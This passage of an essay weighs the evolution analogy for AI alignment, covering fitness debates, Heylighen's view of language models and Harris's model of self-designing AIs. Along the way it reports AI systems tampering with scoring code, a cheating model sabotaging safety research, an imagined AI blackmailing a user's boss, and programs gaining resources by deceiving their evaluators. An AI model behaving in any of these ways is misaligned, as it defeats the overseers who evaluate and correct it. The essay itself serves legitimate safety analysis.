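Jacob Cannell, the other party to the debate, draws the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that one should judge a design by its results. To him, it doesn't matter that people enjoy sex with contraception or rarely think about their genes if the species does extremely well. By his reckoning, humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical species of great ape. A species that thought about nothing but fitness might have done worse.

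Cannell also argues that if general intelligence usually broke the link between desires and reproduction, we should expect to find traces of species that developed technology, lost interest in having young and died out. Nobody has found any. He accepts that we could not have observed our own extinction, but other species could have left ruins. He adds that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, as noble families did when they worried about their bloodlines. If other motives too often failed to lead to children, the genes of such people would spread.

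The absence of ruins from failed technological species is weak evidence, because nobody has found traces of successful ones either. Humans are the only known case, and the outcome is not yet settled. Genes for wanting large families would also take many generations to spread, while contraception and schooling have changed family size within a few.

The main objection in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* is about how to measure evolutionary success. A critic writing as TekhneMakre points out that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose that carriers of a gene always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads, so that non-carriers average 1.2 offspring when it is rare and 0.8 when nearly everyone has it. The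 gene goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 97 generations. By then carriers average only about 0.88 offspring, and the population is shrinking towards extinction.

Trees are a milder example. A bush that grows a trunk takes light from its neighbours, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and whole species, which would work against such a gene, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre is right about what selection mostly does within a population. By that standard, people who choose small families spread their genes less than they could, even while the species grows.

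Even apart from relative frequency, "success" has several meanings. The marine bacterium *Pelagibacter communis*, with about 10²⁸ living individuals, far outnumbers humans. Plants, especially trees, have the most biomass, while algae and grasses lead by the energy that flows through living things. Humans come first by the total energy a species controls, including fuel and electricity. Almost any group can come first if the measure is chosen after seeing the results. Cannell could reasonably answer that he only needs to show that humans have not failed, even if they don't come first.

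Cannell also accepts a limit to his comparison. Human success is an average over billions of people with different desires. He thinks a single AI suddenly taking over the world would be dangerous, more like one medieval person acquiring overwhelming magical powers. He expects power to be spread among many AIs instead. Each would care a little about humanity, and their selfish aims would conflict and largely cancel out. But those aims would cancel out only if the AIs' faults were independent, and AIs that developers trained in similar ways might share the same fault.

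### Fitness as the strength of selection

Other critics of the analogy deny that fitness was ever the target of selection. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths, so she lets all the pale ones breed and only half the dark ones. Pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark ones, but she is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly she favours it. Birds that eat the more visible moths can produce the same difference in fitness without a breeder. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this account, concluding that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of the four definitions it examines. One can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

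On this view, selection favoured many traits in people, including sexual desire, love of children and concern for status, and people still have them. Sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it, and some foraging societies practised infanticide. Parents also had to want the child, and most people apparently still want children. In a study published in 2022, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal surveyed adults in Michigan and found that about 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted any. If training an AI to care about people is like selecting people to care about their children, the historical record is encouraging. Developers could also train an AI solely to care about people, whereas selection gave people many competing desires.

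This reply is right that fitness is not a fixed property that selection gradually built into people. But if the target is whatever traits selection happened to favour, people match it almost by definition. AI developers, by contrast, have a particular aim, and they can select only on what they observe. A breeder who wanted pale moths but judged them by lamplight might end up with moths that looked pale under a lamp and grey in the sun.

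Old desires can also lead to new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but this fear helped to eradicate smallpox only in the twentieth century, when it was combined with new knowledge. Those who find the record encouraging reply that our ancestors would have understood the achievement and been glad of it. That may be true of smallpox, but the two sides dispute whether people would be equally glad of what an AI did with its trained desires.

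Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people do not aim at fitness. Cannell and TekhneMakre could agree on every fact about human motives and still disagree about whether humans are a success, because they measure fitness differently. The dispute over childlessness is about how strong the desire for children is compared with other desires, and surveys can help settle it. Settling either dispute would not let us predict what a training method will produce.

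### Heylighen on language models

Heylighen, who traces values to an organism's need to keep itself alive, concludes that large language models have no values of their own. These models learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them according to people's ratings of their answers. They don't produce their own parts or look for electricity, and they would stop if the power failed. They have "acquired preferences" from their training and users, but no drive that would give them goals of their own. Animals evolved a desire to dominate because they compete for resources. Developers and users select AI for being useful, which in Heylighen's view makes it submissive.

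He also rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Language models learn facts and values together from the same texts. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, because people condemn such killing. He thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest making paperclips out of human flesh.

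Another common argument is that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to gain power and remove obstacles. Heylighen replies that no agent could work out how to do this for a single fixed goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has more than 10⁸⁸ sequences, and the number in the real world is unlimited. Intelligent agents need many partly conflicting values to decide what deserves attention, and those values also limit one another.

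The point about origins is sound, since natural selection has not given language models a drive to survive. But if models absorb values from human writing, they can absorb ambition, rivalry and the fear of death as well as kindness. A system can also do harm without a drive of its own. Heylighen imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and he relies on further safeguards to prevent this. If learned morality ruled out harmful steps as reliably as he says it does in the paperclip case, those safeguards would be unnecessary. The argument from chess counts only against perfect planning, since chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

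Experiments suggest that trained systems sometimes pursue the reward they were trained on, sometimes pursue something that accompanied it during training, and sometimes develop other tendencies as well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some leading models raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code instead of doing the task. Also in 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider bad behaviour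 largely disappeared, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned to pursue.

Heylighen also concludes that language models cannot suffer. He reasons that a distressing conversation leaves no trace in a model except the text itself, and threatens no process that keeps the model alive. The first reason is weak, because a person who could form no new memories could still be in pain. The second depends on his theory that feelings require a body that maintains itself. Barlassina and Hayward's account of unpleasant experience as the command "less of me!" has no such requirement, though it doesn't show that language models have experiences.

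### Programs that design their successors

Heylighen's reassurance depends partly on what people select AI for, and that could change if AI systems begin to design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process. Each program designs new programs with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI program's successor could be completely different from its parent. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which no line returns to an earlier design.

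A program with lower immediate fitness can eventually have the larger line of descendants. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Q has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, P's line is three times as large as Q's. After three generations, Q's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 512 to 3.

Harris calls the quantity that matters the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's line after s generations, its lineage exponent is

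g = lim Z(s)^(1/s), as s goes to infinity,

where the limit exists. Here it is 1 for P and 2 for Q. As with plants that share the weather but differ in individual luck, one takes the arithmetic mean of fitness within each generation and the geometric mean across generations. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's already includes the growth of every line that comes from it.

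Biology has a similar effect, which Harris calls the survival of the flattest. Imagine a peak in a fitness landscape, with the fittest genotype at the top and worse ones around it. If mutations scatter offspring around the peak, the population's long-run growth factor is

f · [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2),

where f is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary, and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the square of the peak's width. With two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives growth of about 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide gives about 0.90, so its population wins. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this kind of outcome.

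Average fitness does not always rise in Harris's model. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which copies itself unchanged forever. Good designs then cannot disappear, and locked copies of the best ones eventually outgrow everything else. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

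High fitness does not guarantee that programs are useful, since people may give computing power to the wrong ones. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, under the same two conditions the population approaches a fitness of 13, with both at their maximum. This is a problem for Heylighen's claim that selection for usefulness makes AI safe, because people can select only for apparent usefulness. Heylighen concedes something close to this point when he warns that chatbots flatter their users and confirm unhealthy beliefs.

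The result depends on Harris's assumption that a program can deceive without losing any capability. If a program had to give up two units of capability for each unit of deception, the fittest programs would not deceive at all. His model also leaves out the possibility that AIs communicate with each other, combine their designs or respond to what people do.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. A high average score would also offer little protection where one bad program could cause a catastrophe.

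The model does not represent what the programs want. Harris treats the design of successors as a mechanical process and thinks attributing intentions to the programs is unhelpful here. A line could take over because its programs tried to please people, because they tried to obtain computing power, or because they happened to design good successors without trying to do either.
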